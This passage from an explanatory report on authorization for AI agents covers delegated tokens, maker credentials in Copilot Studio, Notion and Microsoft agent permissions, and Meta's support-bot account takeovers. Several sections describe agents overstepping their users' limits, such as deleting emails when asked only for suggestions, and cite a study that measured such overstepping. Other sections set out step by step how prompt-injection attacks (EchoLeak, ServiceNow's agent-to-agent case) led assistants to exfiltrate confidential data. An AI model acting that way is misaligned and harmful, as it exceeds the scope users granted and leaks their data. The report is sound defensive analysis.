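An earlier version had failed one of the prepared attacks. It checked whether the amount was greater than the ceiling, so it allowed a payment of NaN ("not a number"), a special value in programming languages that never counts as greater than anything. Ordinary code can therefore get authorization wrong too, but someone can find the faulty line and fix it for every later call, which isn't possible with a model's bad judgement.

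The evidence for ScopeGate is limited because the payments were simulated, the main demonstration used a fixed output in place of a live model, and the same person wrote both the program and the 48 attacks. ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls, but that result is statistically compatible with a false-refusal rate of about one in four. It controls only tool calls, so it does not restrict what the model writes to the user.

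ScopeGate checks calls against the operator's policy, but its published procedure doesn't look up the user's rights. If Ana and Carla request the same refund under the same policy, they get the same answer. To enforce Ana's rights, the program would also need her verified identity and a record of what she may do.

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put such a check and recommend using several of them. A check near the model can take the task and the conversation into account, but software that calls the tool by another route will bypass it. A check at the service that holds the data is hard to bypass, but it often has access only to the identity behind the credential, with no information about the task. The check at the service is the important one for keeping Ana within her rights, because it requires her identity and the requested action but not her reasons.

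### Chains of agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents, and the user's identity can be lost in the process. Suppose Ana asks a personnel assistant what she would earn on parental leave. The assistant sends a payroll agent a short message requesting a named employee's leave pay, and the payroll agent logs in to the payroll system with its own account. If the assistant's model wrote Ben's name in the message, by mistake or because Ana prompted it to, the payroll agent returns Ben's pay even though every login was valid.

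Surapani and colleagues describe how the limits on a user's request can be lost when one agent delegates to another. The first agent gives a helper agent a summary of the task that leaves out some of the context. The helper then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the program but not the user. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one message contains hidden text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The payment service accepts the finance agent's credential and makes the payment.

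Telling the model about a read-only limit wouldn't be much of a safeguard, because the model might ignore it. If the token permits only reading, the payment service refuses any other request.

Rights should therefore shrink, or at least not grow, at every handover. If *C*₁ is the set of actions that Ana's token allows the personnel assistant and *C*₂ is the set that the assistant passes to the payroll agent, then *C*₂ must be a subset of *C*₁. For Ana's question, *C*₂ might contain a single action, reading her own salary. The payroll agent could then pass on to a third agent only that action or nothing.

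Token exchange can support this but doesn't guarantee it. A token can list the whole chain of agents, with the current one first and earlier ones nested behind it. But Jones and colleagues specify that a service must base its decision on the token's main contents and the current agent, and that earlier agents are "informational only". So if Carla has barred the personnel assistant from salaries, the payroll system will not apply that limit when the payroll agent calls. The authorization server has to build the limit into the new token's scope, and the standard leaves that decision to the firm.

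Cancelling rights has a similar gap. An exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so if Carla cancels Ana's first token, any tokens that agents have obtained with it may keep working until they expire. This is a good reason to have them expire within a minute or so.

Anyone holding a type of token called a macaroon can add restrictions to it, such as "only this file" or "only until noon", but can't remove them. An agent can therefore restrict a token before giving it to a helper, and the helper can't undo the restriction.

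Dantuluri and Sundi looked for such limits in three agent frameworks and the MCP specification. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. The three frameworks had no built-in way to confine a helper that an attacker had taken over, although none of them claims to be an authorization system. MCP did somewhat better because its tokens work at only one server, but its rules don't narrow rights as they pass from one agent to the next.

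They then built a broker, a program through which every tool call must pass. At each handover, it issues a shorter-lived, narrower token that only the receiving agent can use. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a captured helper with an ordinary shared token could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5. The ratio between these numbers means little because the researchers chose how large the environment was and how narrow the tasks were. But with the broker, the damage depended on the size of the task rather than the size of the firm, and this carries over to real systems.

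Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is not a good reason to leave it out. But the test used a synthetic environment and no live model, and the researchers work for a company that sells a product based on the same principles. The one weakness they report in their broker is that an attacker who can impersonate the helper can use the helper's token.

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) treats this loss of the user's rights as one of thirteen risks that arise when agents in a company work together. In its test environment, one record lists the fields that the requester may receive, and other records contain information that the requester should not get, so the researchers can check whether the agents disclose too much. One fix the paper describes is passing the requester's permissions along with the handover, roughly as a well-made token does.

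### Models as judges of access rules

These controls exist because builders don't trust the model to make access decisions, but some researchers would let it. *LLMAC* (2026) proposes using a language model to make these decisions, on the grounds that models can learn conditions that are awkward to write as fixed rules, such as those that depend on the time or the stage of a process. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) explores training a model to answer or refuse according to the user's role.

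The most direct test is *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025). Each database in two collections had four roles, from an analyst who may read everything to a junior employee who may read only a few harmless tables. A model received the access rules, a role and a question, and had to write a database query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise.

On the simpler collection, GPT-4o-mini allowed about 29% of the requests it should have refused. This fell to about 14% when one copy of the model wrote the query and another checked it against the rules. Both this pair and a model specially trained for the task did worse with long policies, which are what real companies have. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and unnecessary refusals, the pair dropped from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones, and the specially trained model dropped from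 0.77 to 0.55.

All four models in that study were small and are now old, and newer ones do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), published in July, tests whether models stick to higher-priority instructions when others conflict with them, and scores two kinds of authorization separately:

| Model | Capability authorization | Parameter authorization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6 | 95.7 |
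| Kimi K2.5 | 66.7 | 84.9 |

A perfect score weakens the argument that models can't follow access rules, but it covers only the cases in the test, and a determined user will look for others. If a model wrongly allows one request in a hundred, independently each time, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A file system that refuses Ana once will keep refusing her unless someone changes her rights.

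The study by Klisura and colleagues also contains a good reason not to use a model for this job, apart from its error rate. To mark the answers, the researchers used an ordinary program to determine which requests the rules allowed. It compared the tables and columns in each query with those open to the role. Where a firm has written its rules down that precisely, a database can apply them exactly, and a model can at best match the database's decisions.

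The model's judgement matters more for limits that aren't in any access control list. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could delete, and the agent also deletes some of them. Her access rights allowed the deletion, but she had only asked for suggestions. The researchers ran 286 tasks with four models in several configurations, and deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. Agents overstepped these limits in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate for individual configurations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, and letting the models reason for longer barely changed the average.

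Most of the agents' overstepping happened without an attacker. They overstepped in 23.5% of runs with innocent pressure and 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions. The rate was 14.0% in runs where they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% in runs where they didn't, although this doesn't prove that consulting made them more careful. Commercial products can overstep too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reports that when the researchers asked Claude why it had gone ahead, it answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

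The agent also has to judge what information to share. A token can establish that Ana may read a colleague's phone number, but not whether the number belongs in her email to a customer. *CI-Work* (2026) tested whether office agents could pass on what a task needed while holding back sensitive details, and found violation rates from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, both older models.

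## Agents that run on their creator's rights or their own

A delegated token can limit an assistant to Ana's rights only if Ana logs in and already has access to what the job requires. Much useful work doesn't meet both conditions, so companies let the agent use its creator's credentials or give it rights of its own.

Under both designs, the file system allows the same access no matter who is using the agent. But Carla's stored login gives the agent access to everything she needs for her job, whereas a new account for the agent gives it access to very little until somebody grants it more.

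Automatically triggered work is the clearest reason for an agent not to rely on a user's rights. Microsoft's training material describes an onboarding agent that starts when a new employee appears in a database. It sends a welcome message, creates a list of tasks and sets up the newcomer's access. No user starts this agent, so it has no user's rights to inherit.

Customers are a different case, because they are present but have no rights in the company's internal systems. If a customer asks a shop's assistant where a parcel is, the assistant can't open the delivery records if it is limited to the customer's rights. The shop has to give the assistant access and use other software to pick out the right parcel.

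Companies also want answers drawn from data that the person asking is not allowed to see in full, as Carla does with the pay guidelines. Duffy (2026) describes a real example on Microsoft's support forum. Duffy had built an agent that answers questions using data from ServiceNow, a system for managing support requests. Duffy had read-only access to ServiceNow, considered this sufficient, and wanted the agent to use that access for everyone. A coworker eventually pointed out the setting that does this, "maker-provided credentials".

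### Credentials in Microsoft Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no programming. A builder adds tools to an agent, such as a connector (a ready-made link to another service) or a flow (an automated series of steps). For each tool, the builder chooses between end-user credentials and maker-provided credentials, which Microsoft also calls author authentication.

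With end-user credentials, the agent shows its user, Ana, a login card the first time a tool requires her to sign in, or uses her existing session. The tool then runs under her identity. With maker-provided credentials, the tool uses the stored login of Carla, who created the agent.

Ana can use whatever operations Carla has put into the agent, and they run with Carla's rights, though Ana doesn't get Carla's password. If the agent's only tool looks up the number of leave days for a named employee, Ana can find out Ben's leave days and little else, but if the tool runs any query on the personnel database, she can reach every record that Carla can. Microsoft's security researchers classify this as a path to privilege escalation and say that builders often create it by accident when they publish an agent with a convenient test setting still in place.

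Microsoft recommends using the creator's login only for low-risk jobs, such as looking up the support team's phone number for a postal code or fetching a weather forecast. For data that only some people are allowed to see, it recommends using each user's own login. Builders can't always follow this advice, because users can't sign in to tools on some channels, including mobile apps, though they can on Teams, SharePoint and a company's own website.

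It is unclear how often builders use their own login for riskier jobs. The Microsoft researchers include author authentication among ten mistakes that they see in real organisations. *Inside Copilot Studio*, by the security company BeyondTrust, lists a "maker credentials anti-pattern" (a common design that engineers advise against) among its findings. Both descriptions suggest that the practice is familiar, but neither source measures how common it is. A company can count its own cases with a Microsoft search query that lists published agents with author authentication.

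The same researchers describe a help desk agent that combines several such mistakes. Someone in the support team connects the agent to an internal database so that it can look up customer information. The builder then decides that users needn't log in, since only colleagues have the link and the data belongs to employees anyway. Without a login, the database can't apply each user's rights. The agent has more than half of the ten faults on the researchers' list.

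### Which credentials Copilot Studio uses by default

Descriptions of the default conflict, sometimes within one article. The Microsoft researchers write that author authentication is "the default setting of certain tools", which they don't name, and a few lines later that tools use end-user credentials by default. The answer depends on the part of the agent:

| Part of the agent | Default | Can the builder change it? |
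|---|---|---|
| Connectors and flows | User's credentials | Yes, after a warning |
| MCP tools | Probably the user's credentials | Yes |
| Event triggers | Creator's credentials | No |

According to Microsoft's documentation of its security scan, user authentication is the default for connectors and flows, and the scan warns builders who switch to their own login. Connectors already worked this way in early 2025, according to Microsoft's instructions from that time.

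The entry for MCP tools is an inference. Microsoft brings MCP servers into Copilot Studio as connectors, so they should have the same default, but the documentation of the scan mentions only connectors and flows. *Copilot Studio AI Agents*, a catalogue entry for a security query, confirms that creators can choose their own login for these tools, since it describes how to find agents set up this way. It recommends replacing the creator's login with a managed identity, an account that the platform runs on a program's behalf.

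An event trigger starts an agent when something happens in another system, such as a file arriving in a folder. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* says that triggers can use only the creator's login, and that before publishing, builders see a warning that this may let users reach data and systems they aren't authorized to access themselves.

A 2025 Microsoft notice, reposted by Ferreira in *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, describes another arrangement, in which a builder can share a triggered agent with colleagues who each set it up and switch it on. The agent then works in the background on that colleague's behalf. This would be a good design because it would combine unattended work with inherited rights. But the notice contradicts the trigger documentation, so a builder would be unwise to rely on this arrangement without testing it.

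Some of the confusion probably comes from a separate administrator setting that controls which kinds of credentials builders may choose. By default it permits both, so although a new connector starts with the user's login, a builder can switch it to the creator's unless an administrator has disallowed that.

### Forbidding the creator's login

An administrator can remove the option to use maker-provided credentials. According to Microsoft, the change takes effect immediately for every tool of every agent, existing or new, in an environment, which is a separately managed area of the platform with its own agents and rules. When Ana next opens a conversation, the personnel assistant prompts her to sign in to the services it uses, and after that she can access only what her own accounts allow. The restriction also covers flows inside an agent and prevents builders from storing other credentials,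 such as API keys, which are passwords that programs use with each other.

Microsoft scheduled this control for 30 October 2025, according to a notice that itelio republished. A later notice on itelio's site gives 25 August 2026 as the date of general availability and confirms that the restriction is off unless an administrator turns it on.

The restriction has a considerable drawback. Every tool call now needs a signed-in user, so agents that run on a schedule, respond to events or work in the background fail for lack of credentials. The onboarding agent would stop welcoming people. Duffy's agent would keep running, but it would no longer answer anyone without access to ServiceNow.

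The restriction applies to a whole environment, so a company could allow the creator's login in one environment for scheduled agents and forbid it wherever employees share agents with each other. Microsoft recommends the restriction particularly for shared agents that reach internal systems. It also suggests limiting how widely builders may share an agent. That limit would matter even more in the environment for scheduled agents, where the creator's login would still work for anyone who could start a conversation with the agent.

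### Notion's agents and the editor rule

Notion, whose software holds companies' notes, documents and databases, instead gives each of its Custom Agents its own permissions, separate from any user's. Notion's *Custom Agents security features* states that, as a result, anyone who can use an agent may get information through it that they couldn't open directly.

Notion's main safeguard is a warning. When Carla shares an agent, Notion lists the sensitive things the agent can reach and asks her to confirm. The list covers private pages, email and calendar data, connections to other companies' software, and everything shared with the whole workspace. Carla is supposed to consider whether everyone she is sharing the agent with should have access to all of it.

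An editor can't expand the agent's access to other software through a connection someone else set up. If Carla has connected the agent to Slack, the workplace chat service, only she can add channels or let it reply where it could previously only read. Ben, another editor, can remove her connection, but to change the settings he must set up a new one himself.

For every resource connected to an agent, at least one of the agent's editors must have access. If all the editors lose access to a resource, the agent stops running. Suppose Carla and Ben are the editors and only Carla may read the pay guidelines. When Carla leaves the firm, no remaining editor can open them, so the agent stops.

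Notion's rule addresses a common fault in agents that run on stored logins. The Microsoft researchers warn about agents whose owners have left, and about forgotten agents that nobody has used for weeks but anyone with access can still call. The rule at least ensures that some current editor can open each file.

But the rule covers only editors, and Ana is a user. As long as Carla stays, the agent can keep using the guidelines to answer Ana. The rule also applies to each resource separately, so the agent can have more access than any one person. If Carla can open the guidelines and Ben can open the sales accounts, an agent that they edit together may read both. Ben could then access the guidelines through the agent, even though it complies with the rule.

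Notion makes an agent's access easy to see by listing the agent in the share menu of every page it can open, next to the people who have access. Anyone with full access to the page can remove the agent. If the agent ran on its creator's credentials, the page's owner would see only Carla's name in such a list and would have no reason to suspect that forty colleagues were also using her access through the agent.

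### Agents that colleagues share files with

Microsoft's Agent 365, a system for running agents inside its office software, lets a company treat an agent much like a new employee by giving it an entry in the staff directory, an email address and a place in chat groups. Microsoft calls such an agent an autonomous user.

An autonomous user gets much of its access from colleagues who share things with it in the course of ordinary work:

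| What a colleague does | What the agent can then read |
|---|---|
| Adds it to a Teams channel | All posts, files and meeting transcripts, including future ones |
| Adds it to a group chat | The shared history, files and links, and new messages |
| Copies it into an email | The whole thread and its attachments |
| Shares a file or folder | The file or folder, until someone withdraws access |

In a guide written while the product was in preview, Microsoft warns that the agent may summarise this content for people who had no access to the original, regardless of its permissions or sensitivity labels. A sensitivity label marks a file as confidential, for example, and restricts what people can do with it, but that protection doesn't extend to a summary. Microsoft's advice is to "treat agents as public collaborators".

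Suppose Carla copies such an agent into an email thread about Ben's appraisal to get help with the wording. A week later, Ana asks the same agent what the personnel department has been working on. The agent is allowed to read the thread, so no access check fails, and its answer could include a summary of Ben's appraisal. Carla would have exposed the appraisal to Ana by copying in the agent, without ever making a decision about Ana's rights.

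People can make the same mistake with a human assistant, but the assistant would usually realise that an appraisal is private. Microsoft lists agents' lack of human judgment about sensitive content as a risk. It warns users when they share something and records what agents do in audit logs. Like Notion's warning, Microsoft's depends on a person predicting who will use the agent later and what they will ask.

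### The Instagram account takeovers

An incident at Meta in the spring of 2026 shows how much damage an agent with its own authority can do when a check is missing. In March, Meta had launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram, promising that it would resolve account problems from start to finish (Meta, 2026). The assistant could take actions such as resetting passwords, changing privacy settings and updating profiles, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had also begun to offer it to some people in the US and Canada who could not log in.

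The recovery system can't inherit rights from that last group, because people who have forgotten their passwords can't log in to prove who they are. It has to act on its own authority, which covers every account that somebody might need to recover. The safeguard is a procedure for confirming that the person asking is the owner, which here meant sending a link to the email address on file.

The company explained what went wrong in a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026). The attack took four steps:

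1. The attacker told the support tool that they were locked out of an account belonging to somebody else.
2. They asked for a password reset link and supplied an email address of their own.
3. The system should have compared this address with the one on the account and rejected the request. Because of a bug, it sent the link to the attacker.
4. The attacker set a new password and logged in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

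Doing this took no technical skill. In *1st June 2026*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of language models, quotes a message from a video of one attack. The attacker politely asks the bot to link a new email address to the target's username. Willison thought this hardly counted as prompt injection.

Meta discovered the breach on 31 May, about six weeks after it began on 17 April, according to the filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The filing lists 20,225 people affected. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, a New York Times report based on internal Meta documents, give a larger total of about 34,000 accounts, of which attackers breached 20,000 and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Meta's count may be lower because it covers only accounts without two-factor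 authentication that an intruder had probably entered. The letter to Nebraska describes that state's count of 37 as an upper bound, since the real owners may have requested some of the resets.

The compromised accounts included those of a home security company, a senior US Space Force official and the Obama White House, whose dormant account began posting insults about President Trump. The intruders could have read private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth, although Meta says it doesn't know what they looked at.

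Meta insists in its letter that the support tool "worked properly" and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. Willison argues that Meta should never have given a chatbot the power to skip through the whole recovery process. These positions are more compatible than they sound. Ordinary code should compare the two email addresses, and a model that was better at detecting suspicious requests would have been a poor substitute for that check. A plain web form connected to the same faulty code would presumably have let the same people in.

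Still, the bug did so much damage because the system behind the chatbot could reset any account's password. The request had the right form and used a permitted action, and only the value of one field was wrong. Per-call authorization is meant to catch that kind of mistake. If a builder forgets such a check but the agent inherits its user's rights, the system that holds the data can still block the request. The recovery tool had no such second check, except on accounts whose owners had turned on two-factor authentication.

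Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and promised to fix the email check before relaunching. It has a reason to bring the tool back, because automated support agents had helped 30% more people in the US and Canada recover hacked accounts in the previous year, a spokesperson told Isaac and Tan.

### Accountability and narrow grants

Supporters of giving agents their own rights argue that this makes the agents easier to hold to account. If the personnel assistant runs on Carla's login, the file system's log can't show whether she or the assistant opened the pay guidelines. With a separate account, the assistant's actions appear in the log under its own name, and an administrator can switch it off without locking Carla out. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Copilot Studio agents now run under their own identities, in preview, which lets a company keep an inventory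 of them. However, an agent with its own identity may still have tools that use the creator's login, so the inventory doesn't show whose rights each tool uses.

This is a strong argument against using the creator's credentials but a weaker one against inherited rights. A log that names only the assistant doesn't show that Ana made the request. A delegated token can name both Ana and the assistant, so a company that uses such tokens gets better records from inherited rights than from a separate account. A separate account helps most with scheduled work, where there is no user to record.

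The other argument is that an account made for one job can have very few rights. Suppose Carla gives the assistant an account that may read only the staff handbook and the pay guidelines. If the assistant has tools for reading and changing files, its source of rights determines what Ana could do through it:

| Source of the assistant's rights | Files it can open for Ana | What Ana gains beyond her own rights |
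|---|---|---|
| Ana | Staff handbook | Nothing |
| Carla's login | All four | Reading the other three, and changing all four |
| Its own narrow account | Staff handbook, pay guidelines | Reading the pay guidelines |

Carla's login is by far the worst choice, because Ana could use the assistant to edit the access register. The narrow account exposes one file, and it has an advantage over inherited rights when Carla is the user. With inherited rights, hidden instructions in a document she asks the assistant to summarise could make it change the register, which the narrow account doesn't allow.

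The exposure depends as much on who uses the agent as on the agent itself. An assistant that can read the appraisals gives Carla no new access, but once someone shares it with Ana, it lets her bypass the access control list. Sharing an agent in effect gives people access to everything the agent can open, which is why Notion attaches its warning to sharing.

Narrow grants also tend to widen over time. An agent in a Teams channel can read whatever people post there later, and the figures Parkinson and colleagues collected on unused permissions suggest that companies rarely revoke rights an account no longer needs. Someone has to review the agent's account as they would an employee's, and each time compare its rights with the list of people who may use the agent.

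For scheduled work and for serving customers, giving the agent its own account is better than using its creator's, provided that ordinary code decides which records each customer gets. The creator's login is hard to defend for anything beyond harmless lookups, since its main advantage is that the creator already has it. When employees have different rights to the data they ask about, it is still safest for the agent to inherit the rights of the employee asking.

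Carla's assistant needs more than one of these, because access to appraisals should follow the rights of the person asking, while the assistant needs an account that can open the pay guidelines for everybody. The assistant therefore has two sources of authority, as Hardy's compiler did. Copilot Studio sets credentials separately for each tool, so Carla can fix the appraisal tool to the user's login and restrict the guidelines tool to a single file. No wording of Ana's question can then make the guidelines tool fetch an appraisal, but the tool can still fetch the guidelines, and the model may repeat them to her.

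## What inherited rights do not prevent

Suppose Carla removes the personnel assistant's guidelines tool, so that the assistant has only the rights of the person asking. The file system will then refuse the model's request for any file that Ana may not read. But it only enforces the access control lists, which may be wrong. It also has no record of who wrote the text the model is following or who will read the answer.

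### Access rights that were already too broad

Three years ago, Carla saved a spreadsheet of everyone's salaries in a folder that the whole firm can open, and then forgot about it. Ana could have read it at any time if she had known it was there, but nobody went looking for it, so the salaries stayed private. When Ana asks the assistant what people in sales usually earn, the search finds the spreadsheet, the file system confirms that she may read it, and the model includes her colleagues' salaries in its answer. This isn't privilege escalation, because Ana's rights always covered the file.

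*Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025) calls employees' access to more information than their jobs require "internal oversharing". Minasyan, who works at Microsoft, attributes this mostly to settings, such as a site open to the whole organisation, a sharing link that defaults to everyone, or a file whose permissions no longer match those of its folder.

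The Australian government had this problem in its 2024 trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*, some participants reached documents they should not have had permission to open, largely because their agencies had not secured the files before the trial. One agency's representative said this was a data management problem and "not a Copilot issue". That is a fair description of the cause, but the permissions were presumably just as loose before the trial, and Copilot led people to the files. Guidance from the WA Government (2025) warns agencies in Western Australia about the same effect.

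Two surveys suggest that many companies have the problem or fear it. ShareGate, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders in seven countries. HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* reports that 29% said AI tools had already brought up sensitive data that should not have been accessible, and another 8% didn't know. Although 93% said their governance of Microsoft 365 was ready for AI, only about half had reviewed content and permissions across the whole organisation. CoreView, another vendor, surveyed 279 people who make decisions about Microsoft 365. *Two-thirds of firms delay Copilot over SharePoint risks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that two-thirds said their organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, CoreView's chief executive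 said senior leaders were pausing because of "a decade of sharing links and permissions nobody cleaned up". Both companies sell remedies and relied on respondents' own accounts, so the figures are better evidence of worry than of how much data leaked.

The remedies either correct the permissions or hide the files from the assistant. These are the main ones for SharePoint, where Microsoft's customers keep most shared files:

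| Measure | What it does | Can Ana still open the spreadsheet? |
|---|---|---|
| Site access review | Prompts the site's owner to correct its permissions | No, once the owner removes her |
| Restricted access control | Admits only people on a new list, whatever the old permissions allow | No, unless she is on the new list |
| Restricted content discovery | Keeps the site out of Copilot and company-wide search | Yes, if she finds it another way |

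Hiding a site is quick to set up but can be slow to take effect. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that a site with more than 500,000 items may take over a week to disappear from Copilot. It also warns that overusing the setting makes Copilot's answers incomplete, because Copilot has less to draw on. The setting originally exempted files that a user had recently opened or edited, but a notice from Microsoft (2026) announced the end of that exemption in late July.

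Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* presents a related feature as a way to gain time to review permissions, and that seems the right use for both. If the spreadsheet stays open to everyone, Ana can still follow an old link to it.

An access review also has to cover inactive sites. Minasyan describes an automatic weekly check of the 100 most active sites, which would probably miss a forgotten folder. A separate tool looks for inactive sites and sites without an owner, and is more likely to find Carla's spreadsheet.

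### Planted instructions and borrowed rights

Perfect access control lists would not have stopped EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company Aim Security found in January 2025. Copilot can read whatever email and files its user can. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how an outsider with no account at the company could have exploited this:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions meant for Copilot.
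2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and its search retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the planted instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The program that displays the answer fetches the image automatically, which sends the address, with the details in it, to the attacker.

The employee never had to open the email or click on anything. Copilot read only files the employee was allowed to read, so the attacker was in effect using the employee's rights, and a check of those rights would not have blocked any of the reads.

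Microsoft's product had several safeguards, including a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links and a list of approved image sources. Aim Security found a way past each of them. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, in May 2025, before it became public, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

Reddy and Gujral suggest marking text from outside the company and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. This would probably help, but it still relies on the model to comply. Keeping outside email and internal documents in separate inputs would be a stronger safeguard, although Copilot could then no longer answer a question that needs both, such as whether a supplier's offer fits the budget. Another safeguard is to stop the display program from fetching anything from outside addresses, so that a manipulated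 model has no way to send data out.

It is hard to block every route by which data can leave a large product. The security company Varonis found another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, SearchLeak, which OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) recorded in June. Attackers could use a specially constructed link to steal emails and authentication codes. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that Varonis also found, which worked through a link too and which Microsoft patched in August. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a similar case at Salesforce in 2025, where the planted text arrived through a public web form. The data could leave through an expired web domain that Salesforce still trusted and that cost $5 to buy.

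The attacker can also be a colleague. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a finding by the security company AppOmni about Now Assist, the AI platform of ServiceNow, whose software handles support requests. Now Assist lets agents find each other and pass on work they can't do alone.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, created a user who could file support tickets but not read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket with instructions hidden in its description. When an administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, the agent called a second one, which could read and change records. Together, they copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the low-privileged user's own ticket, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, agents gave the attacker's account an administrator's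 role, which is vertical privilege escalation.

Accounts differ on whose rights the agents used. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes a low-privileged agent recruiting a higher-privileged one, which suggests that each agent had its own rights. But AppOmni's report says that Now Assist agents run by default with the rights of the person who started the interaction, and ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* confirms this. The second agent was more powerful because it had more tools, but both agents' rights came from the administrator. Inherited rights therefore failed to prevent the attack. It would not have worked if the ticket's author had run the agents, because the system would have refused to open the confidential ticket.

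The case also shows a gap in Siu and colleagues' formal condition for a confused deputy, which is met only if the user lacks a right to the target. The condition doesn't include the attacker, and the administrator had a right to the ticket, so by that condition there was no failure. Karp's looser definition, which requires only that someone else designates the resource, fits both this case and EchoLeak.

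ServiceNow replied that the agents were working as intended. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello thinks customers should have to switch it on themselves. The feature did work as built, and customers can configure it more safely. But AppOmni found that agents published to the same channel automatically join the same team, often without anyone noticing, so many customers may not know they have a choice.

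AppOmni, which sells software for monitoring agents, recommends splitting agents into small teams so that an agent that reads tickets can't recruit one that changes records. It also recommends requiring a person to approve each action by tools that change records or send email. Costello told AdExchanger that only a human in the loop would really fix the problem, but conceded that this undercuts the point of automation. An administrator who has to approve fifty routine updates a day may well start approving them without reading them.

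David C repeats the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This would have blocked the copying without anyone having to watch for it, because while reading the ticket, the agents would have had only the rights of the user who filed it. But it would also have prevented them from doing most of the administrator's legitimate work on that ticket.

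### Edit access to an agent

Ben offers to improve the assistant's answers about sales bonuses, and Carla gives him permission to edit its instructions. He could add an instruction to copy every appraisal the assistant can open into a folder of his own. If Ben runs the assistant, he gets only his own appraisal, but the next time Carla asks it something, it runs with her rights and copies everyone's appraisals into his folder.

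The difference between using an agent and editing it is easy to write down. Let *T* be everything the agent's tools can reach, and let *U*₁ to *U*ₙ be what each of its *n* users may access. The first user can reach *T* ∩ *U*₁ through the agent. An editor can direct it at anything in

*T* ∩ (*U*₁ ∪ *U*₂ ∪ … ∪ *U*ₙ),

although the editor has to wait until the right person runs it. To read the data, the editor also needs the agent to have some way of sending or saving it. In Carla's firm, this set includes the access register if the assistant has a tool for changing files. Ben could use Carla's rights to add himself to every column, and from then on he wouldn't need the assistant.

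Edit access to an agent's instructions is more dangerous than the ability to plant text in a document. Developers train models to give the builder's instructions priority, so a model that follows Ben's addition is behaving as designed. A filter that looks for instructions hidden in data won't detect the addition, because it is part of the agent's own instructions. A skill file in a shared SharePoint folder carries the same risk if everyone who can edit the folder can edit the skill.

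*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* demonstrates a version of this with an agent from an outside developer. A user installs a web search agent whose system prompt, which the user can't see, tells it to have the front door unlocked before each search. It has no tool for this, so it messages the agent that controls the house's locks, which opens the door. The researchers got similar results on several multi-agent frameworks. These were staged demonstrations, and nobody knows how often insiders misuse edit access at work.

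The simplest precaution is to guard an agent's instructions as carefully as the access register and give edit access only to people whom every user would trust with their login. For a personnel assistant that Carla uses, that might mean Carla alone. Larger companies can't always keep the group so small, and some encourage all employees to build agents. The data company Immuta reviews employees' agents before publication and requires approval for each new connection to other software, according to its security chief, Michael Scott, in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*.

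A review at publication doesn't catch a line that someone adds a month later, so each new version needs its own review. Reviewers also have to consider who will use the agent. An instruction to save copies of everything in a shared folder may be harmless in an agent for the sales team but serious in one that Carla uses.

### Answers that several people read

The argument for inherited rights assumes that only the user sees the output, but in a group chat, one person asks and everyone reads.

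Microsoft deals with this in agents that people build in SharePoint and add to a chat in Teams, its messaging software. Microsoft's *Share an agent from SharePoint in Teams* sets out what happens when someone puts a question to such an agent:

1. The agent checks the permissions of the person asking and uses only sources that this person may read.
2. If everyone in the chat may see the answer, the agent posts it.
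3. If some members lack access, the agent holds the answer back and offers the person who asked a private preview. The others see a message that the response is under review.
4. The person who asked decides whether to share it. If they do, the answer appears with their name as the person who asked for, reviewed and shared it. If they don't, the agent tells the group so.

If the chat includes guests or people from outside the company, the agent does not answer at all. Microsoft scheduled upgrades to SharePoint agents for mid-November 2026, which may have changed some of these details.

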